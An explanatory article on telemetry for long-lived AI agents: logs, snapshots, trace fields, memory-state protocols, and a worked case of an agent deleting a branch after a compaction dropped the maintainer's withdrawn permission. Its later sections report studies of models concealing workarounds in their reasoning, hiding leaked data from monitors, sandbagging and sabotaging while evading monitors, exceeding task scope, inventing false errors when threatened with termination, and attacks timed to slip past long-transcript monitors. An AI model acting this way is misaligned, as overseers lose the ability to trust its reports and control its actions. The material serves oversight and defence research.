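# Runtime state telemetry for long-lived AI agents

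## Event logs and state snapshots

An AI agent is a language model that works on tasks by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop of model calls, carries out the tool calls and stores the agent's memory. Some agents now run for days or weeks and keep memory, unfinished tasks and permissions from one session to the next. What such a long-lived agent does next depends on this persistent state as well as on its context, the text that the model receives at each call. Runtime state telemetry is the recording of an agent's state while it runs, so that people or programs can tell what it is doing and whether it has gone wrong. The simplest kinds of record are event logs and snapshots.

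An event log lists, in order, what happened to an agent, such as the model writing text, a tool returning a result or a user typing a correction. A snapshot is a copy of the agent's state at one moment, such as its memory files, open tasks and permissions at noon on Tuesday. In a bank statement, the payments are the log and the balance is the snapshot. Anyone who has the opening balance and every payment can work out the closing balance, but nobody can work out the payments from the balance.

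Most of the telemetry that agent platforms export consists of event logs. Operators tend to ask about the agent's current state. The operator of a coding agent, for instance, may want to know whether it can still merge changes into the main branch, which plan it is following, and whether it still has its note about an unreliable test. It therefore matters how far a log can answer these questions.

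### Rebuilding the state from the log

Replay computes an agent's current state from its starting state and the events since then. Let s₀ be the starting state, e₁ to eₙ the events, and f the rule the harness uses to turn a state and an event into the next state. Then s₁ = f(s₀, e₁), s₂ = f(s₁, e₂), and so on up to the current state, sₙ. Many databases recover from a crash this way. Replay gives the right answer if s₀ was saved, if the log contains every event that changed the state, in order, if f always returns the same result for the same inputs, and if the replay uses the same f as the original run. All of these conditions are hard to meet for an agent built on a language model.

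A language model draws its text at random from a probability distribution, so a second call with the same context can return different text. Fixing the random seed only partly prevents this. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, has a field for the seed, but its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result". If a repeated call reproduces the original output 99 times in 100 and the misses are independent, a run of 500 model calls comes out identical with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

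A standard workaround is for the harness to log each model output as an event, so that the replay can read the recorded text instead of calling the model. The rest of f is the harness's own bookkeeping, which is ordinary code. The log must therefore contain the full text of every output, which many platforms leave out by default. When the context gets too long, the harness may replace it with a shorter summary so that the agent can go on, which is called compaction. This adds to the text that the harness must log, because the summary is itself a model output. If the log has an entry for the compaction but not the text of the summary, the replay cannot continue past that entry.

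The model an agent uses can also change. UiPath (2026), which sells a platform for building agents, told customers that agents on Claude Sonnet 3.5 would move automatically to Sonnet 4.5 on February 27, 2026. Anyone who re-ran those agents' January events in March would have called a different model.

Some changes happen outside the agent. For example, if a human pushes a commit that breaks the tests on the main branch, the agent's stored note that the branch passes its tests becomes false. The agent's event log doesn't record this, and a snapshot of its memory shows only the unchanged note. Detecting the error requires comparing the note with the repository.

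Rerunning tool calls is dangerous when they have side effects. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent state, describes a finding by Zheng and colleagues that after a restore from a checkpoint, the model phrases its requests slightly differently and the outside service treats them as new. The agent can then send a payment twice or reuse a permission that was already used up. The remedy is to record irreversible effects and replay the record instead of repeating the call.

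Missing events are probably the most common problem. Cloudflare, a cloud company that hosts agents, warns in its tracing documentation that traces, its linked records of what an agent did, are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation", and it may cut off long messages, reasoning and tool results at a size limit. One lost event can make every later state in the replay wrong, and the replay still finishes without an error. Regular snapshots limit the damage because an operator can start from the latest one. The operator can also use them to check the log. If the state rebuilt from Monday's snapshot differs from Tuesday's snapshot, either an event is missing or something changed the state without being logged.

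*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a runtime for agents that do long jobs on the command line, builds the pairing of event log and state snapshot into the harness. A configuration file divides the job into phases (planning, implementation, review, repair) and lists the permitted moves between them. For each run, StateM keeps a record outside the model's context that contains the current phase, the history of moves, the outcome of every check, timestamps and pointers to evidence files. When the agent asks to change phase, StateM verifies that the move is listed, runs the exit checks and the steps that save progress, and only then updates the current phase and appends the move to the history. If a check fails, the agent stays in its old phase and StateM records the failure. After a restart or a compaction, the agent can query the record to find out where it is in the job instead of working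 it out from a long terminal transcript.

Qin and colleagues note that StateM restores only its own recorded state. It can't recover unsaved work or the model's lost context, and it can't reverse an action in the outside world. They also grade the checks whose outcomes are recorded. A command that the host machine runs gives evidence that others can reproduce, while a ticked checklist remains the agent's own claim, even when it is stored in a structured field.

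Qin and colleagues suspect that an authoritative snapshot makes agents work better. Their working hypothesis is that agents go wrong when they must infer the current state from a growing history. GPT-5.5 with StateM succeeded in 92.1% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, compared with 83.1% in a public reference run. This is weak evidence for the snapshot in particular, because the score also reflects StateM's phases, prompts and checks, which had been repeatedly tuned on the same benchmark. The reference was also a previously published run with its own agent version, not a fresh control.

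### One step of the repository agent as a trace

The repository agent is an invented example of a long-lived agent, a coding agent that looks after one code repository for weeks. It works for the repository's maintainer, the person in charge of the code. On its nineteenth day, its task is to clean up old branches. A step is one model call together with the tool call or message that follows from it. In the step below, the model decides to delete the branch `release-2.3`, and a tool deletes it.

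A trace consists of spans, each of which records one timed operation. In Cloudflare's documentation, an `invoke_agent` span covers a whole turn, from the request to the agent's reply. Each model call, tool run and human approval has its own span nested under it, and a subagent's work appears under the operation that started it. A turn can contain dozens of steps. This turn adds a `chat` span for the model call and an `execute_tool` span for the deletion. The values in the table are invented, but the field names are OpenTelemetry's.

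| Span | Field | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent repo-maintainer` | `gen_ai.agent.name` | `repo-maintainer` | the agent program, the same for every copy |
| | `gen_ai.agent.id` | `repo-maintainer-production` | this one agent, stable across sessions |
| | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `conv_0419` | the session |
| `chat model-x` | `gen_ai.request.model` | `model-x` | the model that the harness asked for |
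| | `gen_ai.response.model` | `model-x-0901` | the model that answered |
| | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 41,300 | the length of the prompt |
| | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 212 | the length of the answer |
| | `gen_ai.input.messages` | switched off | the chat history that the model received |
| `execute_tool delete_branch` | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `delete_branch` | the tool |
| | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `{"branch": "release-2.3"}` | what the model passed to the tool |
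| | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | `{"deleted": true}` | what the tool returned |
| | `error.type` | absent | the class of error, if there was one |

Every span also has a trace identifier, its own span identifier, its parent's identifier, and start and end times. The parent identifiers link spans into a tree, but only within a single trace, and on Cloudflare a trace is one turn. If the agent writes a memory note on day 4 and acts on it on day 19, no parent link connects the two events, but their shared `gen_ai.agent.id` does. This arguably makes it the most important identifier in the table for a long-lived agent. OpenTelemetry requires it only "if applicable", and requires the conversation identifier only when one is available.

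Token counts are easy to record and reveal nothing private. If a prompt falls from 180,000 tokens to 30,000 between two consecutive `chat` spans, the context was probably compacted, and this drop is visible even on a platform that has no event for compaction. The counts don't show what the summary left out.

Telemetry tools differ in whether they record message content by default. OpenTelemetry makes `gen_ai.input.messages` and the system instructions opt-in. Cloudflare's own agent framework, Think, stores messages and tool payloads only if the developer turns this on. Flue, another framework that Cloudflare supports, stores messages, instructions, tool arguments and results unless the developer turns this off, so two agents on the same dashboard can leave very different records. When messages are recorded, each `chat` span contains the whole chat history that went into the model, so it is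 a snapshot of the context at that call. It omits memory that the harness didn't load and permissions that the harness keeps in its own settings.

The names may still change, because OpenTelemetry gives these conventions the status "Development", which comes before "stable". Greptime (2026), a database vendor that has followed the releases, lists changes to the generative-AI part in every version from 1.37 to 1.41: version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.40 added a span for retrieval and counts of cached tokens, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens and a span for workflows. The status was still Development as of May 2026. Around that time, the work moved to a separate repository for generative AI, linked from OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* on the old page. TrueFoundry, another vendor, reports that the new repository also carries the Development label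 and now lists memory operations and a `plan` span among the things to record.

Under OpenTelemetry's guidelines, existing software should keep emitting the version of the names it already uses by default and offer the newest version through a setting. This keeps dashboards from breaking. But if an agent runs across an upgrade, the same fact may be recorded under one name in March and another in June, so a query over the agent's whole life has to include both.

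### The IETF draft of July 2026

Conventions specify what to call a field, but not which events an operator should record. Four authors at CAICT, a Chinese research academy, attempt to answer that question in *Agent Runtime Telemetry System* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They submitted it on 6 July 2026 as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. The draft is in its first version and is not a standard. Its intended status is only "Informational", it expires on 7 January 2027, and, according to its cover text, it should be cited only as "work in progress".

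The draft uses the IETF's keywords for levels of requirement. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks something an implementer may skip for a good reason, and MAY marks something optional. The draft has software collect data both at the network gateway, where it can monitor passing requests, and inside the agent's own runtime.

| | At the gateway | Inside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| MUST | trace identifier; start and end times; input and output tokens and estimated cost; request status; identifiers for tenant, agent and model; reporting that does not block the request; support for sampling | matching trace identifier; an identifier for every span and its parent; inputs, states and outputs of each span with timestamps to the millisecond; the full life of each tool call, with parameters, results, status and retries |
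| SHOULD | a map from traces to the agent's spans; access control; masking of sensitive data | **creation, reading, updating and deletion of memory**; the order of tool calls; identifiers for agent, session and tenant; model version; sampling; masking |
| MAY | network measurements such as packet loss; business labels | joining traces across subagents; processor and memory load; local storage of events during a network outage, for later delivery |

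An implementer who has a reason to skip memory operations (the entry in bold) can leave out every write to the agent's memory and still conform to the draft. This matters for a long-lived agent because those writes are how one session affects the next. The draft does require the retry count of a tool call. It neither requires nor recommends a snapshot of stored memory, and it has no field for the agent's permissions.

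Replay is also unreliable, because the log may be missing events. The gateway must support sampling, which lets it keep only a share of the traffic, and the agent's side should support it too. Storing events through an outage is optional. These rules are sensible for measuring latency, where a tenth of the requests gives a good estimate of the whole, but calculating a balance by replay requires every payment.

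The draft's metrics have the same emphasis. There are about two dozen, including tokens per request, time to the first token, the slowest one per cent of response times, error and timeout rates, and messages between agents. Nearly all are familiar from running web services. The nearest thing to a measure of the agent's state is `context_window_usage`, the share of the model's maximum context that is in use. It gives early warning of a compaction but doesn't measure whether the context holds the right things. Wang and colleagues then use software to compare the metrics with a baseline and raise alerts, so the alerts can't cover state that the metrics don't capture.

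The text is a first version and is inconsistent in places. One chapter lists the parameters and results of tool calls under a MUST, while a later one lists the same fields under a SHOULD. According to the security section, which is more cautious than the introduction, implementers should treat telemetry as the runtime's attested account, not as ground truth. Where no outside gateway checks the data, its correctness depends on the agent and its runtime being intact.

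### What platforms export in late 2026

Traces in OpenTelemetry's format have become easy to get. Cloudflare's agent tracing covers Think, Flue and the widely used AI SDK, and can send spans to any destination that accepts OpenTelemetry's protocol. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic launched trace export in public beta in October for its Messages API, hosted agents and development kits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also emit OpenTelemetry data. According to Honeycomb, a monitoring company, it sets the conversation identifier, model and tool name itself. UiPath has had trace export in public preview since early 2026.

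Cloudflare's *Diagnostics channels* documents an unusually full set of events about the agent's own upkeep, separate from the traces. They cover scheduled tasks, interrupted runs and their recovery, repairs to a damaged transcript, and compaction. The compaction event, `chat:context:compacted`, has a field for the reason, which is "proactive" if the harness acted before the context overflowed and "reactive" if it acted afterwards. Another field shows whether the history got shorter; if it didn't, a retry would overflow again. The event has no field for the summary.

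The event for a state change contains even less. Cloudflare emits `state:update` whenever a developer's code calls the function that sets the agent's state, but the payload is empty. The operator can see which agent changed its state and when, to the millisecond, but not the old or new value. By default, then, the log can be used to chart how often the state changes but not to reconstruct it, and anyone who needs the state has to read it directly. The channel is meant to have low overhead and be safe to leave on, and developers can supply code that emits more detail.

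### Six questions to ask of a stored item

On some platforms, an agent's stored state is fairly easy to read. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says the agents' memories are files, which developers can export and manage through an API. An operator could copy these files every night and compare each copy with the previous one.

Suppose one of the files belongs to the repository agent and contains the line "Maintainer approved deleting release branches older than one year." The line is legible and may be true. Ding and colleagues propose six questions for deciding whether an agent should act on an item like this.

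- **Authority.** Who or what permits this item to influence an action? The maintainer did when she wrote to the agent. Whether she still does is what counts, and the text can't settle that.
- **Scope.** For which user, task, tool or period does it hold? It might cover this repository only, or its forks as well.
- **Mutability.** Can someone revise or replace it, does it expire, or is it locked?
- **Provenance.** Which source, at what time and through what transformations? A quotation from the maintainer's message is worth more than the agent's summary of an earlier summary.
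- **Recoverability.** If the item proves wrong, can an operator undo what the agent derived from it and the decisions it led to?
- **Actionability.** Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment that the agent will carry out? The line about branches could pass for history or for a standing order.

The answers to these questions depend on each other. Provenance often supplies the evidence for authority, and the more directly an item leads to action, the more the answers to the other questions matter. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' corpus, 160 deal with mutability, 153 with provenance, 112 with recoverability and 72 with authority. They treat these counts as rough because the corpus is meant to map the literature, not cover all of it.

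A nightly copy of the files helps with mutability, because it shows what changed, and with provenance if the files carry dates and sources. It does little for recoverability, which depends on links between items. A benchmark by Jung and colleagues, cited by Ding and colleagues, tests whether current memory systems carry an update or removal through to dependent entries. The systems scored 3% on one task and 1% on another. A snapshot can therefore contain a correct fact alongside conclusions drawn from its previous version.

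Ding and colleagues' case for recording state covers only state that the agent both keeps and acts on in ways that matter. For the repository agent, that would mean the line about branches and perhaps a dozen others, out of hundreds of notes on code style. A sceptic may object that most agent state is disposable, since a wrong preference can be overwritten, and that fine-grained permissions add overhead and remove hardly any risk if the agent serves one trusted user. Ding and colleagues accept this objection for state that really is short-lived.

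### AOEP-v0 and its pilot

Ding and colleagues turn the six questions into fields that a program can check. Their Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP-v0) consists of an event stream and a snapshot. Both contain more information than ordinary event streams and snapshots.

Every event has one of eleven types, including write, update, delete, quarantine, deny and rollback. It has an idempotency key, which lets the system recognise a write repeated after a restart as the same write. It also has links to the event it follows from, the one it replaces and the one it conflicts with, a trust level for its source, and rules for how long to keep the event. Finally, it has a permission epoch, an integer that goes up by one whenever somebody changes who may do what. A program can compare the epoch when the agent stored an item with the epoch when the agent acts to check whether permissions have changed.

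The snapshot lists deletions, rollbacks, open conflicts (with the candidate values and who supports each), and the current permission epoch of every resource. The test harness sends neutral questions to the system under test, builds the snapshot from the answers, and uses only deterministic checks to determine whether the system followed the rules. It doesn't rely on the system's own claims of compliance or use a language model as judge.

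Ding and colleagues report two scores. One counts obligations met, meaning actions the system must take, such as reporting the current epoch after a revocation. The other counts leaks avoided. A single score would reward forgetting, because a system that stores nothing can't leak a deleted address.

The pilot tested seven systems in nine scenarios, including a revoked permission, a deleted value that survives in a summary, and a poisoned tool result. The memory systems used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to generate answers.

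- A reference program that applies the protocol's rules directly met 15 of 15 obligations.
- A system without memory met none, and passed all 41 leak checks.
- Three systems that store the raw text of events met 7 each, whether they retrieved by recency, by similarity or by putting everything into the prompt.
- Two systems that extract short facts from events did worse. An imitation of Mem0, a memory package for agents, met 4, and the real package in a local set-up met 3. The real package also let a deleted billing address back into what it retrieved.

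All three systems could tell that someone had deleted a value or quarantined an instruction, since a model can read that directly from the text. They failed to report the current permission epoch, block tasks that relied on a lapsed permission or an untrusted instruction, flag a conflict between two people, or log a rollback. If retrieval were the problem, the system with everything in its prompt should have outscored the other two, but all three scored the same. Ding and colleagues conclude that the stores have no place to record such facts. The systems that extract facts discard even the structure that raw text happens to preserve.

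The result held across some changes in model, sampling and data. Four small models from three families met 4 to 7 obligations with the full text in the prompt, and five runs with random sampling met 6 to 8. On recorded calls to AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the reference program met all 7 obligations and the others met 3 to 6.

The reference program's perfect score shows only that the obligations can be met, because the program consists of the protocol's own rules. The models that answered had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that run serious agents in late 2026. A stronger model given the whole event stream might well count the revocations correctly, and Ding and colleagues make no claim about larger models. They also identify a missing experiment, which is to add an epoch, a list of deletions and a trust level to one of the fact-extracting systems and rerun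 the nine scenarios. A much higher score would mean that the present systems merely lack those fields, while a low score would mean that extraction itself destroys information the fields can't restore. Until someone runs that experiment, the pilot supports the modest claim that the memory systems it tested do not expose the state an operator needs to check a permission, which is still a problem for anyone who monitors an agent by reading its memory.

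### A wrong action in which every span succeeds

The deletion of `release-2.3` in the trace above was a mistake. Here is what led up to it.

- **Day 4.** The maintainer tells the agent that it may delete release branches older than one year. The agent saves this to its memory.
- **Day 10.** A customer turns out to be running version 2.3. The maintainer writes in the chat, "Leave the release branches alone from now on." The agent agrees, and saves nothing.
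- **Day 15.** The context fills up and the harness compacts it. The summary keeps the approval, which also stands in the memory file, and drops the withdrawal.
- **Day 19.** The agent gets the task of tidying up, reads its memory, and deletes the branch.

All three spans of that step indicate success. `error.type` is absent, the duration and token counts are ordinary, and the tool returned the expected result. The compaction on day 15 also succeeded, in that the harness ran it on time and it shortened the history. The server accepted the deletion because the agent's access token was still valid. Since day 10, the token's permissions had differed from what the maintainer allowed, but no field in the trace records this difference.

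Recording the message content would not have helped the operator and might have misled her. A reviewer who opens `gen_ai.input.messages` for the call that went wrong would find the approval twice, in the summary and in the memory file, and reasonably conclude that the agent had permission. The withdrawal of that approval is in another trace, from nine days earlier. To find it, she would have to suspect it exists and search by agent identifier, and the platform would have to have kept it. Cloudflare keeps events for seven days on its paid plan and three on its free plan.

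With a permission epoch, the note from day 4 carries epoch 1, and the withdrawal raises the epoch for release branches to 2. On day 19 the harness compares the two numbers before it runs the tool. Because the note is out of date, the harness stops the call or asks the maintainer. Even a system that only records events and doesn't stop the call would show a failed check beside three successful spans.

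This assumes that something raised the epoch number on day 10, when the maintainer only typed a sentence into a chat. In AOEP-v0, events arrive already labelled with their types. In a real deployment, the maintainer would have to withdraw the permission through a command or a settings page, or a model would have to recognise the revocation in the chat, and it would miss some. Writing the withdrawal into the summary is not a substitute. Ding and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which agents violated a user's earlier correction most of the time, even though the correction was in their context and they could recall it. The harness should therefore compare epochs before the tool call, so that the check doesn't depend on the model heeding what it has read.

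## What the agent writes about its own state

Besides spans and memory files, an operator investigating the deletion of `release-2.3` can read three kinds of text about the agent's state. The first is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. Just before the tool call, the model may have written, "This branch is fourteen months old and the maintainer approved deleting old release branches, so I can remove it." The second is the agent's report to the maintainer an hour later, "Removed six stale branches under your policy." The harness may also print a third kind, a status line calculated from its own records, showing one open task, no failed tool calls in the last fifty steps, and a context that is 23% full.

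An agent's reasoning, its reports and its status line are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same log, but they fail in different ways. The reasoning can omit what led to the action. A report can be false, since the model writes it for a reader and nothing forces the model to check the facts first. Ordinary code produces the status line and usually counts correctly, so the main doubt is whether the label accurately describes what it counted.

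### Why reasoning might show the plan

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. A problem with many dependent steps needs more than that, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If it writes them in ordinary language, using words in their normal sense, a reader can follow its reasoning. An agent with a difficult plan, harmful or not, would then have to write that plan down where a monitor can find it. A monitor is any program, model or person that reads such records and scores them for signs of trouble.

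A long-lived agent's reasoning can also show which stored item the agent is acting on. The maintainer's approval appears in the reasoning on day 19 but in none of the recorded trace fields.

Several OpenAI researchers coauthored a mid-2025 paper that described the method as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

One problem is that a model needs written reasoning only for tasks it finds hard, and a lot of damage is easy to do, such as deleting a branch with one tool call. More tasks also become easy as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, describes tests in which Astra had to act without any reasoning. It could do far more than earlier models, even on tasks that demand an immediate numeric answer and so leave it nowhere else to write its working.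 The card cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which suggest that the length of task Astra can do without reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

The text can also be readable without giving the real reason for what the agent did. In an OpenAI test on health queries, testers inserted a change that shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. In another test, on coding tasks that are impossible to do honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as normal code modularisation, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take Astra's milder wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but the wording gives a monitor less evidence of the workaround.

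An agent can write about a limit and then ignore it. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges and looked at a subset of runs that were especially likely to go out of bounds. Astra considered the scope of its task in every one of these runs, but still often attacked targets outside it. A monitor that searched the reasoning for signs that Astra was aware of its scope would have found them even in the runs where it attacked those targets.

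### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer what a model did, or why, from the record it sees. OpenAI measures it with a suite of three types of test, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. Astra performs a task, a second model (GPT-5.6 Sol) answers a question about what Astra did, and the testers compare the answer with labels from a grader.

- **Intervention.** The testers change something, for example by adding a hint to the prompt. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
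- **Process.** The task has few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property.** The testers can measure some property of the output, such as whether the code cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The score, g-mean², is the square of a geometric mean, which works out as

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate).

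The detection rate is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases it flags. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Coin-flipping scores 0.25, and a monitor that catches 90% of positive cases with a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.81.

Guan and colleagues followed two frontier training runs and concluded that training didn't materially reduce monitorability at the scale of the time. But on some tasks where the model could manage with less reasoning, the chain of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell. Astra's results look like a later stage of the same decline.

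| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Inputs and chain of thought | lower at most lengths; the gap narrows as chains get longer |
| Inputs, actions and outputs | higher |
| All of these | lower at most output lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from short chains. Astra more often writes little or nothing, or leaves out the evidence the monitor needs. On several tests, the gap largely closes when the testers compare long chains with equally long ones. The gap remains on the health queries mentioned above and on a test of destructive actions, which is the most relevant test for something like a deleted branch.

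The higher score in the second row partly reflects weaker concealment. In ShadeArena, a test in which the agent has a secret side task, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded HTML comments, while Sol used acrostics, image metadata and captions. Astra therefore scored as more monitorable there, although OpenAI says it tried just as hard as Sol to hide the leak.

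OpenAI also measured controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for a monitor. Each test pairs a benchmark question with an instruction such as "use only lowercase letters" and checks whether the chain of thought complies. Long chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then answered correctly.

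When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, even by monitors built to detect underperformance. OpenAI also gave Astra a normal coding task and a secret sabotage task, such as disabling monitoring or moving protected model weights, in a copy of the company's infrastructure. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that saw only the model's reasoning, but it almost never got past a sensitive monitor designed for the test that could see the whole record. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to harmful tasks that need little reasoning.

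OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, says that monitorability has decreased. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. These are reasons to worry less about Astra's behaviour, but they don't make its reasoning more informative.

The cause of the rise in controllability is unsettled. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the rise. It finds that controllability rose together with the ability to work without reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI doesn't consider the pretraining data, which may now contain many descriptions of laboratories monitoring chains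 of thought. The commentary argues that it would be worse if capability alone were the cause. That seems right, since each stronger model would then be harder to monitor by default, whereas a laboratory could at least try to filter its data.

An operator can rely more on a clean result from a reasoning monitor when the agent wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning than when it wrote 20, so it makes sense to record the length of the reasoning next to the monitor's score.

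### Monitors get worse as transcripts grow

The tests above mostly concern single tasks. An agent that works for days produces a much longer record, which a person or an automated monitor has to read. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, point out that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while benchmarks for monitors rarely go above 100,000.

The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with prompts adjusted to keep false alarms on clean transcripts below 2%. In one test, harmless coding sessions preceded transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, the monitors missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. In the other test, one of the agent's tool calls had an obviously malicious command attached, such as one that sends the user's data to an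 outside address. No monitor caught all of these commands in the long transcripts.

Detection also depends on where the attack appears in the transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall attack and 100,000 after it, the detection rate fell to 5% for a monitor without extended thinking. It fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. Both tests used attacks confined to a short stretch of the transcript, and Martin and Roger expect that attacks spread over many steps could be even harder to detect. An agent could also try to avoid detection by waiting until late in a session to attack.

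Long context can also cause a different error. *Paranoid Monitors* describes tests on lengthened versions of a simulated bank-transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher average suspicion scores than malicious ones. Changing the alarm threshold can't fix a monitor that ranks cases in the wrong order.

Some of the loss is recoverable. In the *Classifier Context Rot* experiments, running the monitor at several points during the session, while the action was still recent, helped. Reminders after every tool call helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones surrounded by 300,000 tokens on each side. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on synthetic examples improved results on very similar examples but little else. *Using Chunked Monitoring to Detect Deception* reports that a monitor reading one chunk at a time caught about 93%, 86% and 45% of the cases that a whole-transcript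 monitor had missed in three categories of deliberate underperformance. These transcripts had at most 150,000 tokens, and the same kind of model can still find a planted sentence in far longer text, so finding a specified sentence is evidently easier than noticing that something is wrong.

Monitoring a long-lived agent in chunks can miss relevant earlier events. A monitor that reads only day 19 would see an approved deletion, without the maintainer's withdrawal of approval on day 10. A monitor that reads all nineteen days might still overlook the withdrawal because it is in the middle of a long record.

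### False reports of success and failure

Operators often rely on an agent's reports about its own state because they are short and arrive without being requested. Two studies from 2026 show how these reports can hide a fault, in one case because the agent's context is contaminated and in the other because the rules leave it no honest way to answer.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of faults in a personal-assistant runtime that had run continuously since March, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. The study covers 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator stayed green. In four of them, a model turned bad input into confident, false text. The clearest case began when a logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page to a cache. A model that wrote a daily digest received error messages instead of news and produced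 an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the runtime delivered to the user as a routine item.

Wu calls this "fail-plausible". The surrounding software had filled the model's context with an error page, and the model wrote fluent text from it, as it normally does with whatever is in its context. It was not trying to hide anything. Old alerts left in the chat history and unlabelled summaries from previous days caused similar fabrications. Long-lived agents are especially prone to this because they carry such leftovers forward.

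The silent phases lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. A human reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, while more than 4,000 unit tests caught almost none. This comparison is biased against the tests, because Wu included only incidents that had already slipped past the automated checks. The same person owns the system and led the study, an AI collaborator helped classify the incidents and draft the paper, and nobody independent checked the classification. The sample also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet. The study is convincing evidence that agents do this, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

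In the other 18 incidents, no model invented anything. Ordinary code can also make a failed run look successful. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a harness that called a model with a setting the model didn't accept, then caught and discarded the resulting error. Every task failed after one model call, but the run finished with a plausible log. The suggested fixes are to stop and report any error, require a minimum number of model calls per task, and check that the memory store is growing.

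*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studies excuses that agents invent. The study was prompted by a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. When a user threatened it with termination, the agent replied three times with a Python error message containing memory addresses, though no such error had occurred. When the user moved on, the agent carried on as normal.

A controlled experiment used agents that had to help a customer but could not take the step that would help. It removed their honest options one at a time as the pressure level rose. At the lower levels, the agent shared data from its prompt, stepped out of its role or sent the customer elsewhere, and it invented no obstacles in 360 turns. At level 5, with the data gone and role-breaking forbidden, it began to describe a slow "hand-off" to a billing module that appeared nowhere in its prompt. By level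 7, it had no honest options left.

Rodríguez and colleagues ran eight 60-turn sessions, four at level 5 and four at level 7, and inventions appeared in six of them. The level-5 sessions had 14 turns with inventions in total and the level-7 sessions had 71, an increase of about fivefold. The researchers report a 3.8-fold increase because they averaged over all four level-7 sessions but only the three level-5 sessions that had any inventions.

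Each level adds instructions to those below it, and levels 2 and 3 had already permitted plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of excuse, so the prompt was partly responsible for the result. The experiment also used a single model, which is old by the standards of late 2026. It still shows that an agent can produce detailed false reports about its own systems when its rules allow no true answer. Real rules can create this situation by accident, for example when an agent must always help and must never mention its restrictions, and the database is down.

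When Rodríguez and colleagues inserted the correct data early, the agent used it, but after several turns of inventing data, it ignored the correct data and kept inventing. They ran each condition only once, so this is only a hint. It fits a risk that Ding and colleagues describe, in which an old summary overrides fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. If an agent saves a false report to memory, that report becomes part of the state it works from in later sessions.

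*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that simple problems, such as broken tools or missing files, can trigger false reports. Agents often gave confident answers without mentioning the problem. Several models created a file locally and presented it as the one they had failed to download.

An operator can check many of these claims against the event log. A real tool failure should leave a span with `error.type` set, so if the agent reports a crash, the operator can look for that span. If the agent claims to have downloaded a file, the log should contain a successful download call. A harness can make both comparisons automatically, without querying the model. This works only for claims about events that the harness logs, so it can't verify a claim such as "I reviewed the code carefully."

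### Can a model report on itself accurately?

Even with a clean context and reasonable rules, a model might not know the answer to a question about the agent's state. It can answer some of these questions by reading its context. For example, an operator might ask whether the agent still has permission to delete branches, which the harness could also look up directly. Other questions require introspection in the stricter sense, which means reporting on what happens inside the model, and message logs don't record that.

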